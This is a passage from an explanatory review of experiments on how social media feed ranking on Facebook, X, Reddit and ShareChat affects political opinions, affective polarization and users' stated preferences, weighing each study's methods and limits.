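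The dispute does not undermine the random assignment or the finding that a chronological feed did not make people significantly less polarized than the feed Meta was running that autumn. But Meta's feed was unusually clean at the time, so the experiment can't show how a chronological feed would have compared with Facebook's ranking in an ordinary month, when the algorithm may do more harm. This is less of a problem for the other two experiments, because both groups in each had algorithmic feeds and the emergency changes presumably affected both. Their results still come from an unusual period.

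Bagchi and colleagues argue more generally that a company that knows it is under study could temporarily improve its feed, because researchers register their plans in advance but platforms don't announce changes to their algorithms. There is no evidence that Meta did this to influence the results. Michael Wagner, a professor the project appointed to observe it, called the studies rigorous and carefully checked, but concluded that Meta had set the agenda in ways that reduced the researchers' independence.

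### Random posts on ShareChat

A chronological feed still reflects which accounts a user chose to follow. For *Hate in the Time of Algorithms* (2025), the economist Aarushi Kalra went further in an experiment on the Indian platform ShareChat, replacing the personalized ranking with randomly picked posts for a random group of users.

These users saw 27% fewer toxic (hateful or abusive) posts, mostly because people with a taste for such posts spent less time on the platform. When they saw a toxic post, they were more likely to engage with it than before, much as Nyhan's participants responded more often to the like-minded posts they still saw.

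In both experiments, changing the feed did not remove the appetite. People may have had that appetite before they joined the platform. But we would also expect this result if years of personalized recommendations had created the appetite, since it could persist after the feed changed.

### Leaving the platform altogether

In *The Welfare Effects of Social Media* (2020), Allcott, Braghieri and colleagues paid Facebook users to deactivate their accounts for four weeks before the 2018 US midterm elections. The people who left knew less about the news, but they felt slightly better and their views on policy became less polarized. Their feelings toward the two parties did not change significantly. They still used Facebook less after the payments stopped.

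That last result bears on one meaning of "losing control" from the first section, that people act against their considered wishes. If people use a platform exactly as much as they want to, a paid break shouldn't make them use it less afterwards. Some participants may have found during the break that they preferred life with less Facebook, though others may just have got out of the habit.

The 2020 project repeated the exercise on a much larger scale, with 19,857 Facebook users and 15,585 Instagram users. The researchers offered a random 27% of them $150 to stay off the platform for the six weeks before the election. The rest received $25 for staying off for only the first week, so the comparison covers about five weeks. Iyer gives the main results:

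| Effect of deactivation | Estimate | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook, affective polarization | −0.031 SD | −0.062 to −0.000 |
| Instagram, affective polarization | −0.030 SD | −0.064 to 0.003 |

The interval for Facebook only just excludes zero. The researchers tested many outcomes, so they corrected for the likelihood that some would look significant by chance. After the correction, neither result was significant. Even if the effect is real, it is unlikely to be larger than about 0.06 SD, or a little over two years of average growth in polarization. The researchers also ruled out effects on turnout of more than about 1.6 percentage points in either direction.

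As in 2018, people who left Facebook knew less about the news, by 0.098 SD. They may have become better at telling true claims from misinformation, but this smaller gain was not significant after correction. Their emotional state improved by 0.060 SD. *Facebook increases political knowledge, reduces well-being* reports a similar trade-off. The larger study did not find the less polarized policy views seen in 2018.

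The average effect of deactivating Facebook also hid a difference between the parties. Deactivation made strong Democrats more polarized. For strong Republicans, the estimate was a decrease in polarization, but it was not statistically significant.

### Why leaving and re-ranking answer different questions

Deactivating a Facebook account removes the posts as well as the algorithm that orders them, so the order of the posts could affect polarization even if leaving Facebook entirely has almost no effect.

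The algorithm could affect polarization even if deactivating an account doesn't, because deactivation removes much more than the ranking. Suppose that quarrels at the top of the feed raise a user's affective polarization by 0.05 SD, while contact with old school friends who vote the other way lowers it by 0.05 SD. If that user leaves, both effects disappear and researchers measure no change. A feed that kept the friends and dropped the quarrels would still reduce polarization by 0.05 SD.

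People who quit Facebook gain free time and lose a source of news, and either could affect their mood regardless of how the feed is ranked. If their mood improves, that is evidence about the effect of Facebook as a whole, so it would be wrong to attribute the improvement to the absence of the algorithm.

A deactivation study compares using Facebook with whatever people do instead, so its results depend partly on whether they watch television, sleep or use TikTok, whose feed is also algorithmic.

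The chronological-feed experiment changed which posts people saw and also reduced the time they spent on the platform. Seeing more posts from untrustworthy sources, seeing fewer rude posts and spending less time there may have pushed attitudes in different directions, and the surveys could measure only the combined effect. The experiments on reshares and like-minded sources are easier to interpret in this respect because time spent barely changed.

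Researchers can also remove just one type of content from the feed. *The Effects of Political Advertising on Facebook and Instagram* describes an experiment in the same project that removed political ads from the feeds of tens of thousands of users for six weeks before the election. Removing the ads had no detectable effect on knowledge, polarization or turnout.

### What a null result leaves open

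After the first papers came out, Meta's *Groundbreaking Studies Could Help Answer the Thorniest Questions About Social Media* (2023) quoted Wagner's observation that the changes to people's feeds "did not reduce polarization or improve political knowledge". The observation is accurate, but it could be true in four quite different situations.

**The algorithm may have no effect on these attitudes.** This possibility is worth taking seriously because, for the median American user, only about 7% of what Facebook showed was about politics, and about 7% was news. Persuasion is also difficult, and its effects tend to fade. In 2020, about 20% of the control group in the Facebook deactivation study voted differently from how they had said they would, so the lack of a visible effect from Facebook can't be explained by saying that everyone had already made up their minds.

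Cunningham concludes from evidence outside the experiments that social media probably does not account for most of the growth in polarization in the United States. Polarization there had been growing for 20 years before social media arrived, much of the growth since 2014 was among people without internet access, and other countries have not seen a similar rise.

**The effect is too small for the experiments to detect.** Cunningham also argues that the experiments were a weak test. He estimates that they reduced a participant's exposure to political content on Facebook by about 15% for a month and a half, after the company had already cut back on partisan material. He guesses that social media's total effect on the country could be 10 or 20 times what such an experiment would measure, though he acknowledges that this multiplier is rough. An individual effect just under 0.03 SD would then imply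 a national effect of about 0.3 to 0.6 SD, or up to about half of the 40-year rise. Ranking does seem to have small effects. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) detected a change of about 0.03 SD with feeds designed to reduce polarization.

**The algorithm may have already changed users' tastes.** In the ten-round example in the previous section, a user comes to like topic B because a system keeps showing it. If researchers switch the system off in round 11, the user still likes topic B, and so does everyone in the control group. The researchers would measure no difference in taste between the groups, even though the system had created that taste. Most participants in 2020 had been on Facebook for years, and Nyhan and colleagues say that their design cannot capture what happened before the experiment. They found no sign that newer users responded differently,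 which is weak evidence against this explanation. A better test is to switch the algorithm on for people who have not been using it, as Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) did on X.

**Comparing the two groups misses any effect they share.** The people with chronological feeds were still reading posts by friends whose own feeds were algorithmic. *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* adds that ranking may change what people choose to post, which the chronological-feed experiment could not detect. *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research* (2025) argues more generally that randomized trials suit outcomes that each person has independently of others, and that the polarization of a society is not one of them. If newspapers write angrier headlines because the ranking rewards them, for example, people in both groups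 will read those headlines. If both groups become angrier by the same amount, the researchers will measure no difference between them.

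## What happens when the algorithm is switched on?

Some X users chose the chronological "Following" feed over the default "For you" feed, so they have been using X without the algorithm. Switching it on for them could reveal effects that Meta's experiments did not detect.

*The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports on this test, which ran in the summer of 2023. The researchers used the survey company YouGov to recruit Americans who said they used X at least several times a month. They randomly assigned each person to one of the two feeds for about seven weeks, and paid them $2.50 for using that feed and returning for a second survey. In all, 4,965 people finished. The researchers worked without X's cooperation or internal data. Elon Musk had owned X for more than six months by then, but he did not endorse Donald Trump until a year later.

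Before the study, 76% of the participants used the algorithmic feed and 24% the chronological one, so the random assignment created two experiments. Of the 1,206 people who started with the chronological feed, 580 had to switch the algorithm on and 626 kept it off. Of the 3,759 who started with the algorithmic feed, about half had to switch the algorithm off.

### Opinions moved in one direction only

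The second survey asked about policy priorities and the news of that summer. These are the raw results for three of the outcomes:

| Outcome | Stayed chronological | Switched on | Stayed algorithmic | Switched off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score for sharing Republican priorities (0–100) | 37.8 | 42.5 | 43.3 | 44.3 |
| Calls the investigations into Trump unacceptable | 19.6% | 25.2% | 23.4% | 22.4% |
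| Has no positive view of Ukraine's President Zelensky | 33.4% | 40.9% | 41.0% | 40.2% |

Switching the algorithm on raised the score for Republican priorities, such as inflation, immigration and crime, by 4.7 points. It made people 5.5 percentage points more likely to call the criminal investigations into Trump unacceptable and 7.4 points less likely to view Zelensky positively. (Small mismatches with the table are due to rounding.) Switching the algorithm off changed each of the three measures by one point or less, and none of these changes was statistically significant.

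Gauthier and colleagues also combined all the questions about policy and current news into one index. People who switched the algorithm on ended up 0.12 SD more conservative, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.04 to 0.21. If 100 people were lined up from most liberal to most conservative, a shift of that size would move the middle person about five places toward the conservative end. For people who switched the algorithm off, the estimate was 0.017 SD, indistinguishable from zero.

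Neither switching the algorithm on nor switching it off had a significant effect on affective polarization or party identification. The estimates for a combined measure of the two were −0.004 SD for switching on and 0.002 SD for switching off. People can apparently move right on current issues without changing party or how they feel about the other side. In Leibniz-HBI's *Does the X-Feed Influence Political Opinions?*, the media researcher Judith Möller calls this typical of media, which tend to affect which issues people find important before they affect stable loyalties.

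### How solid is the effect of switching on?

The result comes from comparing 580 people with 626. The researchers recruited as many people as their budget allowed, without formally calculating the sample size they needed. Groups of this size give a wide confidence interval, so the true effect could be a third of the estimate or well over one and a half times as large.

If the algorithm had no effect, gaps as large as those for priorities and the Trump investigations would each appear by chance about 2% of the time. This is not strong evidence for any single question, because the more questions a survey has, the more likely it is that some will show large gaps by chance. The combined index is better evidence because it prevents anyone from selecting only the questions that showed an effect. A gap as large as its 0.12 SD would appear by chance only about 0.4% of the time.

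Most of the evidence that participants used their assigned feed is self-reported. About 85% said they used it always or most of the time. Among participants who installed a browser extension that recorded their feed setting, the figure was 89%. Participants ignoring their assignment is a minor concern because it makes the groups more alike, which would hide an effect and is very unlikely to create one.

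Dropout could create a false effect. Of the people told to change feeds, 22.7% left before the second survey, compared with 20.9% of the rest. If the people who left were liberals who disliked the algorithmic feed, the remaining group would look more conservative even if nobody had changed their mind. Gauthier and colleagues recalculated the effects under extreme assumptions about who the extra leavers were, and concluded that dropout does not explain the results.

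Participants also knew which feed they were on, so some may have given the answers they thought the researchers wanted. But they did not know the hypotheses, and it isn't obvious why they would guess that the researchers hoped to see less sympathy for Zelensky.

Republicans and independents seem to account for the whole effect, with Democrats' opinions barely moving. The sample is too small to establish this reliably. If it is right, the algorithm mostly pushed people further the way they already leaned.

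*X's feed algorithm shifts users' political opinions to the right* (Dolan, 2026) quotes one of the researchers, Philine Widmer, who accepts that the effects are small by the usual conventions but points out that they emerged in just seven weeks. Nobody knows whether they would keep growing.

### What the algorithm showed people

The browser extension saved the first 100 posts that a participant would see under each setting, whichever feed they were using. An AI model then labeled the posts by political leaning and type of author:

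| Posts per 100 | Chronological feed | Algorithmic feed |
|---|---|---|
| From news organizations | 27 | 11 |
| From political activists | 22 | 27 |
| With conservative content | 15 | 17 |
| With liberal content | 32 | 33 |

The algorithm favored conservative posts, but only by two or three in every hundred, and liberal posts still outnumbered them by almost two to one among these participants. The algorithm had a much larger effect on posts from news organizations, removing more than half of them.

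An independent audit found a similar tilt a year later. Morosini, Cen and colleagues (2026), in *Using AI Agents to Automate Black-Box Audits of Personalization Algorithms at Scale*, ran 1,120 X accounts for 24 days from election day in November 2024. AI agents controlled the accounts, each playing a persona with fixed political views. Right-leaning posts made up a 23.3% larger share of the algorithmic feed than of the chronological one, while the share of left-leaning posts showed no significant change. The boost was about the same for left-wing and right-wing personas, so the algorithm was not simply matching users' politics. The audit supports the finding about content, but it could not test whether the feed changes opinions because it had no human participants.

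These effects could arise without anyone at X wanting a conservative feed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *Study shows X's (Twitter) algorithm moves users towards more conservative political positions* (2026), the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi argues that the algorithm promotes whatever is most engaging, which in this setting happened to be conservative. Posts in the algorithmic feed averaged nearly five times as many likes as posts in the chronological feed. Gauthier and colleagues also cite earlier research that found Twitter's algorithm favored right-wing content before Musk bought the company.

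### How an effect could outlast the algorithm

Gauthier and colleagues propose that the effect persists because people follow activists the algorithm shows them, and then keep seeing those activists' posts after they turn the algorithm off.

The researchers could check which accounts were followed by the 2,387 participants who shared their account names. Among people who had come from the chronological feed, 11.7% of those who switched the algorithm on followed a conservative account at the end, compared with 8.0% of those who did not. They were also more likely to follow conservative activists, but no more likely to follow liberal accounts or news outlets. This is curious, because the algorithm had increased posts from liberal activists by about as much as posts from conservative activists. People who switched the algorithm off did not significantly change which accounts they followed.

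The most direct evidence comes from comparing only chronological feeds. For people who had used the algorithm for seven weeks, the extension also recorded the chronological feed they would have seen without it. In those feeds, the share of posts by conservative accounts was 9.0 percentage points higher than in the feeds of people who had kept the chronological setting throughout, and the share by conservative activists was 6.1 points higher. No such difference existed before the experiment. Since the algorithm ranks neither set of feeds, the difference must come mainly from whom people followed.

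This comparison isolates the mechanism well, but few people contributed to it. Only 599 participants ran the extension at the end. If they had the same mix of starting feeds as the full sample, about 145 had started on the chronological feed. The confidence interval for the 9.0-point estimate runs from 2.6 to 15.5 points.

The extension data also show why turning the algorithm off might have so little effect. Turning it off brought back posts from both liberal and conservative news outlets, but did not significantly change the share of conservative posts. Restoring the news did not move opinions back. If the two kinds of user respond alike, this suggests that losing the news had not moved opinions either.

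### Is the asymmetry real?

A significant effect in one group and an insignificant one in another do not prove that the two effects differ, because the second could be just as large but harder to detect. Gauthier and colleagues therefore tested for symmetry directly and reported the results in their supplement. The figures in the main paper are enough for a rough version of the test.

Turning the algorithm on had an effect of 0.124 SD, so turning it off should have an effect of −0.124 SD if it simply reversed the change. The estimate for turning it off was 0.017 SD, a gap of 0.141 SD. That gap is about 2.9 times its standard error (the typical size of a chance error) and would arise by luck about four times in a thousand. The asymmetry therefore holds for the combined index, but the evidence is weaker for single questions. For the raw answers about the Trump investigations, the same calculation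 gives a gap that would arise by luck about one time in ten.

A small sample alone doesn't explain the off-switch result either. That result comes from three times as many people as the on-switch result, and its confidence interval, calculated the same way, excludes a leftward shift of more than about 0.03 SD.

It is harder to say why the two effects differ, because they were measured in different groups of people. The study did not assign participants' initial feeds, and those who started on the chronological feed had deliberately chosen it. They were slightly older than those on the algorithmic feed, more often white and college-educated, and used X more often and more for hard news.

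Suppose these people read political posts attentively, while users of the default feed scroll past them. The algorithm would then change opinions only in the first group. Turning it off for the second group would have no effect because there would be no change to undo, so the results would be the same even without any lasting influence.

Gauthier and colleagues tried to rule this out. They reweighted each group to match the other on characteristics such as age and education, and the asymmetry remained. They also used these characteristics to predict who would have chosen the chronological feed, and found that people who resembled its users did not respond differently. But they acknowledge that an unmeasured trait, such as a desire for control, could influence both the choice of feed and the response to it.

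In the first table, people who had switched the algorithm on gave much the same answers after seven weeks as people who had been using it all along (42.5 against 43.3 on priorities, and 40.9% against 41.0% on Zelensky). We would expect this if the algorithm had moved its long-term users in the same way at some earlier time. The effect would then have to be complete within seven weeks, with longer exposure adding almost nothing. Perhaps it does level off that fast, but the two groups might also have held different opinions to begin with, in which case the match is a coincidence.

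No one in the experiment switched the algorithm on and then off again, the sequence needed to show that a change in opinion lasts after the algorithm is gone. The journal's press release, Nature Asia's *X's algorithm may influence political attitudes* (2026), glossed over this by stating that the effects "are shown to persist" after users return to a chronological feed. *Algorithm on X effects political views in the USA* (2026), a statement from the University of St.Gallen, where one of the researchers works, says that the followed accounts explain the asymmetry, whereas the paper claims only that they help to explain it. In her interview with Dolan, Widmer also called this explanation a "proposed mechanism" and said the team had not expected such a one-sided result.

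In an inexpensive follow-up study, researchers could take people who had just spent seven weeks with the algorithm, return a random half of them to the chronological feed, and survey everyone again two months later. If the opinions lasted only among people who had followed new accounts, that would fit the proposed mechanism, but a firm test would also need to randomize whether people followed new accounts.

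### Other evidence on followed accounts

No replication of the experiment seems to have appeared by December 2026. Outside experts who commented at publication mostly praised its methods and warned against applying its results to other countries, platforms or years. The results may depend a good deal on when the experiment was run. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) models a chronological feed and finds that the feed lowers engagement on average but raises it in about a third of months. X has also rebuilt its algorithm since 2023, so repeating the study today would test a different system.

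Two other projects changed whom people follow. *How social media creators shape mass politics* (2025) describes a field experiment during the 2024 US elections in which following progressive-minded creators moved people's policy views to the left. Participants who used more social media without that political content became slightly more conservative. Both findings fit the results from X, although the second could have several causes.

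*Unfollowing hyperpartisan social media influencers durably reduces out-party animosity* reports that paying X users to unfollow such influencers improved their feelings toward the opposing party by 23.5% compared with a control group, and that the improvement lasted at least six months. The accounts people follow can therefore have a lasting influence, and users can remove at least some of it by unfollowing accounts, which turning off the algorithm does not do for them. The study also shows that a drastic enough change to someone's feed can change affective polarization.

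### What this means for the Meta results

Gauthier and colleagues suggest that Meta's chronological feed had no political effect partly because participants kept seeing the people and pages the algorithm had led them to follow. This might also explain why quitting altogether, which removes those accounts too, sometimes does have a political effect. Quitting affected policy views in 2018. In 2020, deactivation reduced self-reported net votes for Trump, though the effect missed the researchers' preset significance threshold.

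This explanation works better for some of Meta's results than for others. On X, switching the algorithm on did not change affective polarization either, at least within seven weeks. The X experiment therefore gives little reason to think that Meta's null result for affective polarization hides an earlier effect. It gives more reason to suspect a hidden effect on opinions about policy and current events.

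## What happens when researchers change the ranking themselves?

In their experiment, Gauthier's team could compare only the two feeds that X offers. To test other rankings, outside researchers have begun to reorder people's feeds without the platforms' help.

### How a browser extension reorders a feed

When someone opens X in a web browser, X's servers send a ranked list of posts and the browser displays it. A browser extension, a small program that a user adds to the browser, can intercept and change this list.

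Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues used such an extension with 1,256 American X users in the summer of 2024 for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization* (2025). Their preprint, *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), describes the steps. The extension sent each list of posts to the researchers' server, where a classifier picked out the political ones. A large language model then checked these for eight attitudes, among them animosity toward the other party, support for partisan violence and opposition to bipartisan cooperation. A post that expressed at least four of the eight counted as hostile. The server reordered the posts and sent them back. This took about three seconds when a user first opened the feed, and the control group had the same delay.

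Moving hostile posts down is easy because they are already in the list, but moving them up is harder because outsiders have no access to X's full stock of posts. The researchers therefore collected hostile posts from all the participants' feeds. About once every 30 posts, they took one that matched the user's politics and inserted it at a random position.

### A week with less hostility, or with more

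Piccardi and colleagues ran two experiments in parallel. In one, with 727 people, they moved hostile posts down the treatment group's feed. In the other, with 529, they added hostile posts to the treatment group's feed. Each experiment had its own control group, which saw the feed as X ranked it. The researchers left all feeds unchanged for the first three days to provide a baseline, then altered the treatment groups' feeds for seven days.

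Participants rated the other party on a feeling thermometer, both in short surveys inside the feed and on the day after the experiment ended. The published paper puts both shifts at more than 2 degrees, which the researchers equate with about three years of change in American polarization. The preprint gives the estimates with their 95% confidence intervals:

| Hostile posts | Change in warmth during the week | Change in warmth the day after |
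|---|---|---|
| Moved down | +3.24 (1.21 to 5.27) | +2.11 (0.15 to 4.06) |
| Moved up | −2.56 (−4.53 to −0.59) | −2.48 (−4.79 to −0.17) |

The intervals for the day after almost reach zero, so either result alone would be weak evidence. Together they are much stronger, because if hostile posts had no effect, two separate experiments would both produce results this large in the predicted directions only about once in 3,000 tries. The researchers also registered the experiment in advance, so it is unlikely that they chose the question because it happened to work. They found no detectable difference between Democrats and Republicans.

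The two changes to the feed shifted feelings by a similar amount, although they differed greatly in size. Participants saw an average of 158 posts a day, roughly 17 of them hostile. Moving hostile posts down cut exposure to them by 91%, or about 15 posts a day, while moving them up raised exposure by only 23%, or about four posts a day. The added posts may have each had a stronger effect, since ScienceBlog's *Algorithms Can Pull Us Apart* reports that they scored higher on the hostility scale. The similarity may also be due to chance, because the intervals are wide enough to allow for very different effects per post.

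Participants also rated their emotions from 0 to 100 in the surveys inside the feed. Anger fell by about 5 points and sadness by about 4 when researchers moved hostile posts down, and both rose by similar amounts when they moved hostile posts up. Calm and excitement did not change significantly. Emotions did not differ significantly in the final survey, and Piccardi and colleagues conclude that the effects were probably short-lived.

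According to the notes published with the data for *Reranking partisan animosity in algorithmic social media feeds alters affective polarization*, the final survey asked how often people had felt each emotion while reading social media in the past week, which was the week of the treatment. So another possible explanation is that the extra anger recurred every day, but people forgot it or found no way to express it on a five-point scale.

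Across all groups, 74% of participants said the extension had not affected their experience of X, and others guessed at changes the researchers had not made. This makes it less likely that people were giving the answers they thought the researchers wanted. A new ranking can therefore shift users' feelings by a couple of degrees without their noticing, so asking users whether their feed has influenced them would be a poor way to detect such a shift.

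The effect on engagement is less clear. In the preprint, neither change significantly affected time spent, visits, or the rates at which people liked and reposted what they saw. But ScienceBlog reports that in the published version, people who saw fewer hostile posts spent somewhat less time on X and saw and liked fewer posts overall, but responded slightly more often to the posts they did see. ProMarket's *How toxic content drives user engagement on social media* (2025), which discusses another browser-extension experiment, also warns that a platform may lose engagement if it curbs toxic posts.

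### Five rankings on three platforms

A single week can't show whether an effect survives once people get used to a new feed. In the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, Stray and colleagues altered the feeds of 9,386 people on Facebook, X and Reddit between September 2024 and February 2025. They chose three of their rankings through a competition among researchers and added two themselves. They assigned 2,729 people to a control group, which kept the platforms' own rankings, and gave everyone else one of the five alternatives:

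- Uprank Bridging moved up posts and comments that Google's classifiers rated as compassionate, curious or well reasoned.
- Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic also moved down insults, attacks on people's identity and expressions of moral outrage.
- Challenging Stereotypes replaced political posts with ones that defied expectations, such as posts about liberals taking a typically conservative position.
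- Diverse Approval replaced posts on politics and social issues with ones that a language model expected both the average Republican and the average Democrat to find valuable.
- Add News inserted stories on topics that matched the user's interests, from 95 credible news sources with a range of political views, until news made up as much as 15% of the feed.

These changes were substantial. The two rankings that used Google's classifiers moved the average post by about 30% of the length of the list, or 15 places in a list of 50.

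Averaged over all five rankings, affective polarization fell by 0.027 SD on an index that combines the feeling thermometer with questions about how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the thermometer alone, the gap between the parties narrowed by 1.5 degrees, because people felt warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. In the example in the first section, 1.5 degrees equaled 0.05 SD. The figure here may be smaller because answers about friends changed less than thermometer ratings, or because people in this sample varied more.

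Two rankings had significant effects on their own: "Add News" (0.044 SD) and "Uprank Bridging, Downrank Toxic" (0.042 SD). The estimates for the other three were in the same direction, which Stray and colleagues take as a sign that a fairly broad set of changes might work. However, all five rankings were compared with the same control group. If that group became slightly more polarized by chance, all five rankings would look effective.

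The study also had ten main outcomes. If the rankings had no effect and the outcomes were unrelated, there would still be a 40% chance that at least one would pass the usual significance test. The result is more believable because Piccardi's team had already found a shift in the same direction.

Several outcomes did not change significantly:

- mental well-being;
- knowledge of the news;
- empathy with the other party's supporters;
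- support for partisan violence;
- beliefs about how far the other side supports such violence;
- anger, sadness or disgust while reading the feed.

Surprisingly, even Add News did not improve people's knowledge of the news, though that was its purpose. The null result for emotions is less informative because few people answered the in-feed surveys. General trust in other people, a secondary outcome, did rise by 1.7 points on a 100-point scale.

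The changes made people less polarized but also made their experience slightly worse, by 0.038 SD. The researchers measured experience by asking whether people had recently made a meaningful connection on each platform, learned something useful there, or seen something that affected them badly or seemed bad for the world. Add News and Challenging Stereotypes accounted for most of the decline. Both added posts from accounts the user did not follow, and Stray and colleagues suspect that these may have displaced posts people valued.

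Time on Facebook fell by 0.37 minutes a day and time on Reddit by 0.2 minutes, while time on X rose by 0.32 minutes, or about 19 seconds. The increase from an outsider's reordering suggests that X's own ranking does not maximize the time people spend on the site. X may therefore be able to make its feed less divisive without reducing that time. But this depends on the method, because Diverse Approval reduced time on X, as did moving hostile posts down in the earlier experiment.

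### How lasting is the effect?

The Prosocial Ranking Challenge ran for six months, but the final survey took place in January 2025, when people had used the new rankings for three to four and a half months. Only 3,739 people answered it. Stray and colleagues found no sign that those who dropped out differed between the groups. They also argue that users usually adjust to a new algorithm within about three months, so the effect they measured should remain after the novelty wears off.

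*It's Possible to Reduce Polarization without Reducing Engagement*, a post on the project's site, calls the effects of an algorithmic change "permanent, and potentially compounding". The experiment supports only the weaker claim that the effect is still present after several months of continuous use. All the surveys took place before the feeds went back to normal, so they didn't measure what happens afterwards. If small weekly effects had been compounding, we would also expect a larger total after several months than Piccardi and colleagues found after seven days, although the two studies used different rankings.

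The longer experiment probably had a smaller effect. Stray and colleagues describe their 1.5 degrees as similar to the 2.1 degrees in the earlier study, but the 2.1 degrees cover only warmth toward the other party. The 1.5 degrees also include people's cooler feelings toward their own side, so the change in warmth toward the other party must be less than 1.5 degrees.

### Showing people more of the other side

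Researchers have also changed whose views people see, whether or not the posts are hostile. In *Social media, news consumption, and polarization* (2021), Levy asked Facebook users to subscribe to news outlets from the opposing side. Stray and colleagues report that this reduced polarization by 0.03 SD, or 0.96 degrees on the thermometer. This small effect is compatible with the null result of Nyhan's team, whose participants also saw more posts from the opposing side. But Piccardi and colleagues cite a 2018 experiment by Christopher Bail's team in which exposure to opposing views increased polarization.

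These findings are relevant to the simulation by Kasirzadeh and Evans, in which a system learned to show people opposing posts because those posts made them click more on posts from their own side. If opposing news doesn't have this effect on real people, or slightly calms them, the strategy would not increase clicks.

In *Short-term exposure to filter-bubble recommendation systems has limited polarization effects*, Liu and colleagues (2025) tested whether YouTube-style recommendations polarize people by showing them more of one side, and found limited effects. Stray and colleagues group this study with others on simulated platforms, whose results may not carry over to ordinary use. A short exposure is also weak evidence about the effects of years of viewing.

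The experiments differ so much in length and strength that a larger number does not necessarily mean a more influential kind of ranking:

| Experiment | Platform | Length | Change to the feed | Effect on feelings toward the parties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Piccardi and colleagues, moved down | X | 7 days | 91% less exposure to hostile posts | Other party more than 2 degrees warmer |
| Piccardi and colleagues, moved up | X | 7 days | 23% more exposure to hostile posts | Other party more than 2 degrees colder |
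| Stray and colleagues | Facebook, X, Reddit | 6 months | Five rankings that moved, replaced or added posts | Gap 1.5 degrees smaller; index down 0.027 SD |
| Levy | Facebook | Ongoing subscriptions | News from opposing outlets | Polarization down 0.96 degrees, or 0.03 SD |
| Liu and colleagues | Simulated YouTube | Short-term | One-sided recommendations | Limited |
| Nyhan and colleagues | Facebook | 3 months | Like-minded posts cut from 54% to 36% of the feed | Not significant, within 0.03 SD of zero |
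| Gauthier and colleagues | X | 7 weeks | X's own algorithm switched on | Not significant |

In Science Media Centre Spain's *Independent research shows that X's (Twitter's) algorithm can influence political polarisation*, the computer scientist Walter Quattrociocchi suggests that the results are mixed because changing the political mix of a feed often does little, while changing the amount of animosity in it has a measurable effect. Most of the results in the table fit this explanation, but one from Meta's project fits less well. Facebook's chronological feed cut the share of uncivil posts by almost half, but polarization did not change.

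The amount of politics in people's feeds may explain the difference. Politics made up about 7% of what the median American saw on Facebook in 2020, but 32% of what participants in the 2024 X experiment saw. Piccardi and colleagues admitted only people whose feeds were at least 5% political, which excluded about a quarter of those they screened. Halving the hostility in a feed that has little of it barely changes the feed. The results from X and Facebook therefore need not contradict each other, but we should expect a smaller effect among ordinary users than among participants in the X experiment.

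### Has commercial ranking done the same?

The extension experiments show that whoever sets a ranking can shift people's feelings toward the other party. In Bales's terms, that is a form of power over them. The experiments do not show whether companies' own rankings have made people more hostile.

Piccardi and colleagues compared X's ranking with one that hid most hostile posts and with one that added more of them. The experiment is good evidence that seeing hostile posts increases polarization. But it did not include a feed with no predictive ranking, and such a feed might have shown just as many hostile posts as X's ranking did. Scientific American therefore went too far when it wrote that the experiment provides "compelling evidence that these algorithms cause polarization".

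*Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media* compares Twitter's engagement-based feed with a chronological one. The tweets the algorithm chose expressed more animosity toward the other political side, by 0.24 SD, and made readers feel worse about that side, by 0.17 SD. This is the best evidence that commercial ranking increases exposure to the kind of post that polarizes people. But the study measured reactions to tweets, which may not lead to lasting changes in attitude.

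It is also unclear why the ranking would favor hostile posts. In an exploratory analysis, Piccardi and colleagues found that political posts got more engagement than other posts, but that hostile political posts got no more engagement than moderate ones. An algorithm optimized for engagement might therefore spread hostility mainly by promoting political posts in general.

The estimated harm from X's ranking depends heavily on how many posts an experiment removed or added to produce its effect. As a rough calculation, suppose the ranking adds three hostile posts a day to what a user would otherwise see. Removing about 15 such posts made people 2.1 degrees warmer, or 0.14 degrees per post, so at that rate three posts would make them about 0.4 degrees colder. Adding about four posts made people 2.5 degrees colder, or roughly 0.6 degrees per post, so three would make them almost 2 degrees colder.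 An effect of 0.4 degrees would be hard to distinguish from zero, while one of almost 2 degrees is nearly as large as the effect of the whole experiment.

Affective polarization did not change significantly when Gauthier's team switched X's algorithm on or when Guess's team switched Facebook's off, which suggests that the effect is small. Those tests have the weaknesses described earlier, but unlike the browser-extension experiments, they compared feeds with and without commercial ranking.

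Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment that comes closer to combining the two approaches. The researchers built three feeds: one that imitates the engagement-based ranking on platforms such as X and Meta's, a chronological one, and one that limits the influence of extreme users by ranking toxic posts and people who post constantly lower. The redesigned feed cut exposure to toxic content while people continued to enjoy the platform. By comparing the engagement-based and chronological feeds, the experiment can also test how ranking for engagement affects attitudes. Its results would apply to a real platform only as far as the imitation matches the company's ranking, which relies on data and models that outsiders do not have.

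## Do feeds show people what they say they want?

A change of opinion is weak evidence of lost control, because people often change their minds for good reasons. Stronger evidence is that people keep doing something they would rather not do. Economists distinguish revealed preferences, which they infer from what people do, from stated preferences, which people report when asked. Most feeds rely on revealed preferences. If a user replies to a post, the system treats the reply as a sign that the user wants more similar posts, even if the reply was an insult.

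### Twitter's picks and users' ratings

In February 2023, Smitha Milli and her coauthors recruited 806 American Twitter users for *Engagement, user satisfaction, and the amplification of divisive content on social media*. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the algorithm had chosen for each person, covering the page so the person couldn't see them yet. The researchers also fetched the ten latest tweets from accounts the person followed. They then showed people the tweets from both sets in random order and asked how each tweet made them feel and whether they wanted to see tweets like it.

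The algorithm's picks were more hostile toward the other political side, as described in the previous section. They were also much angrier:

| Algorithm's picks compared with the latest tweets | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 SD | +0.75 SD |
| Anger felt by the reader | +0.27 SD | +0.37 SD |
| Reader wants to see tweets like it | +0.06 SD | −0.18 SD |

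Overall, people slightly preferred the algorithm's picks to the chronological feed, but for political tweets they preferred the chronological feed. Twitter's internal tests had found that the algorithm made people spend more time on the platform, but for political tweets at least, that extra time is a poor guide to what users say they want.

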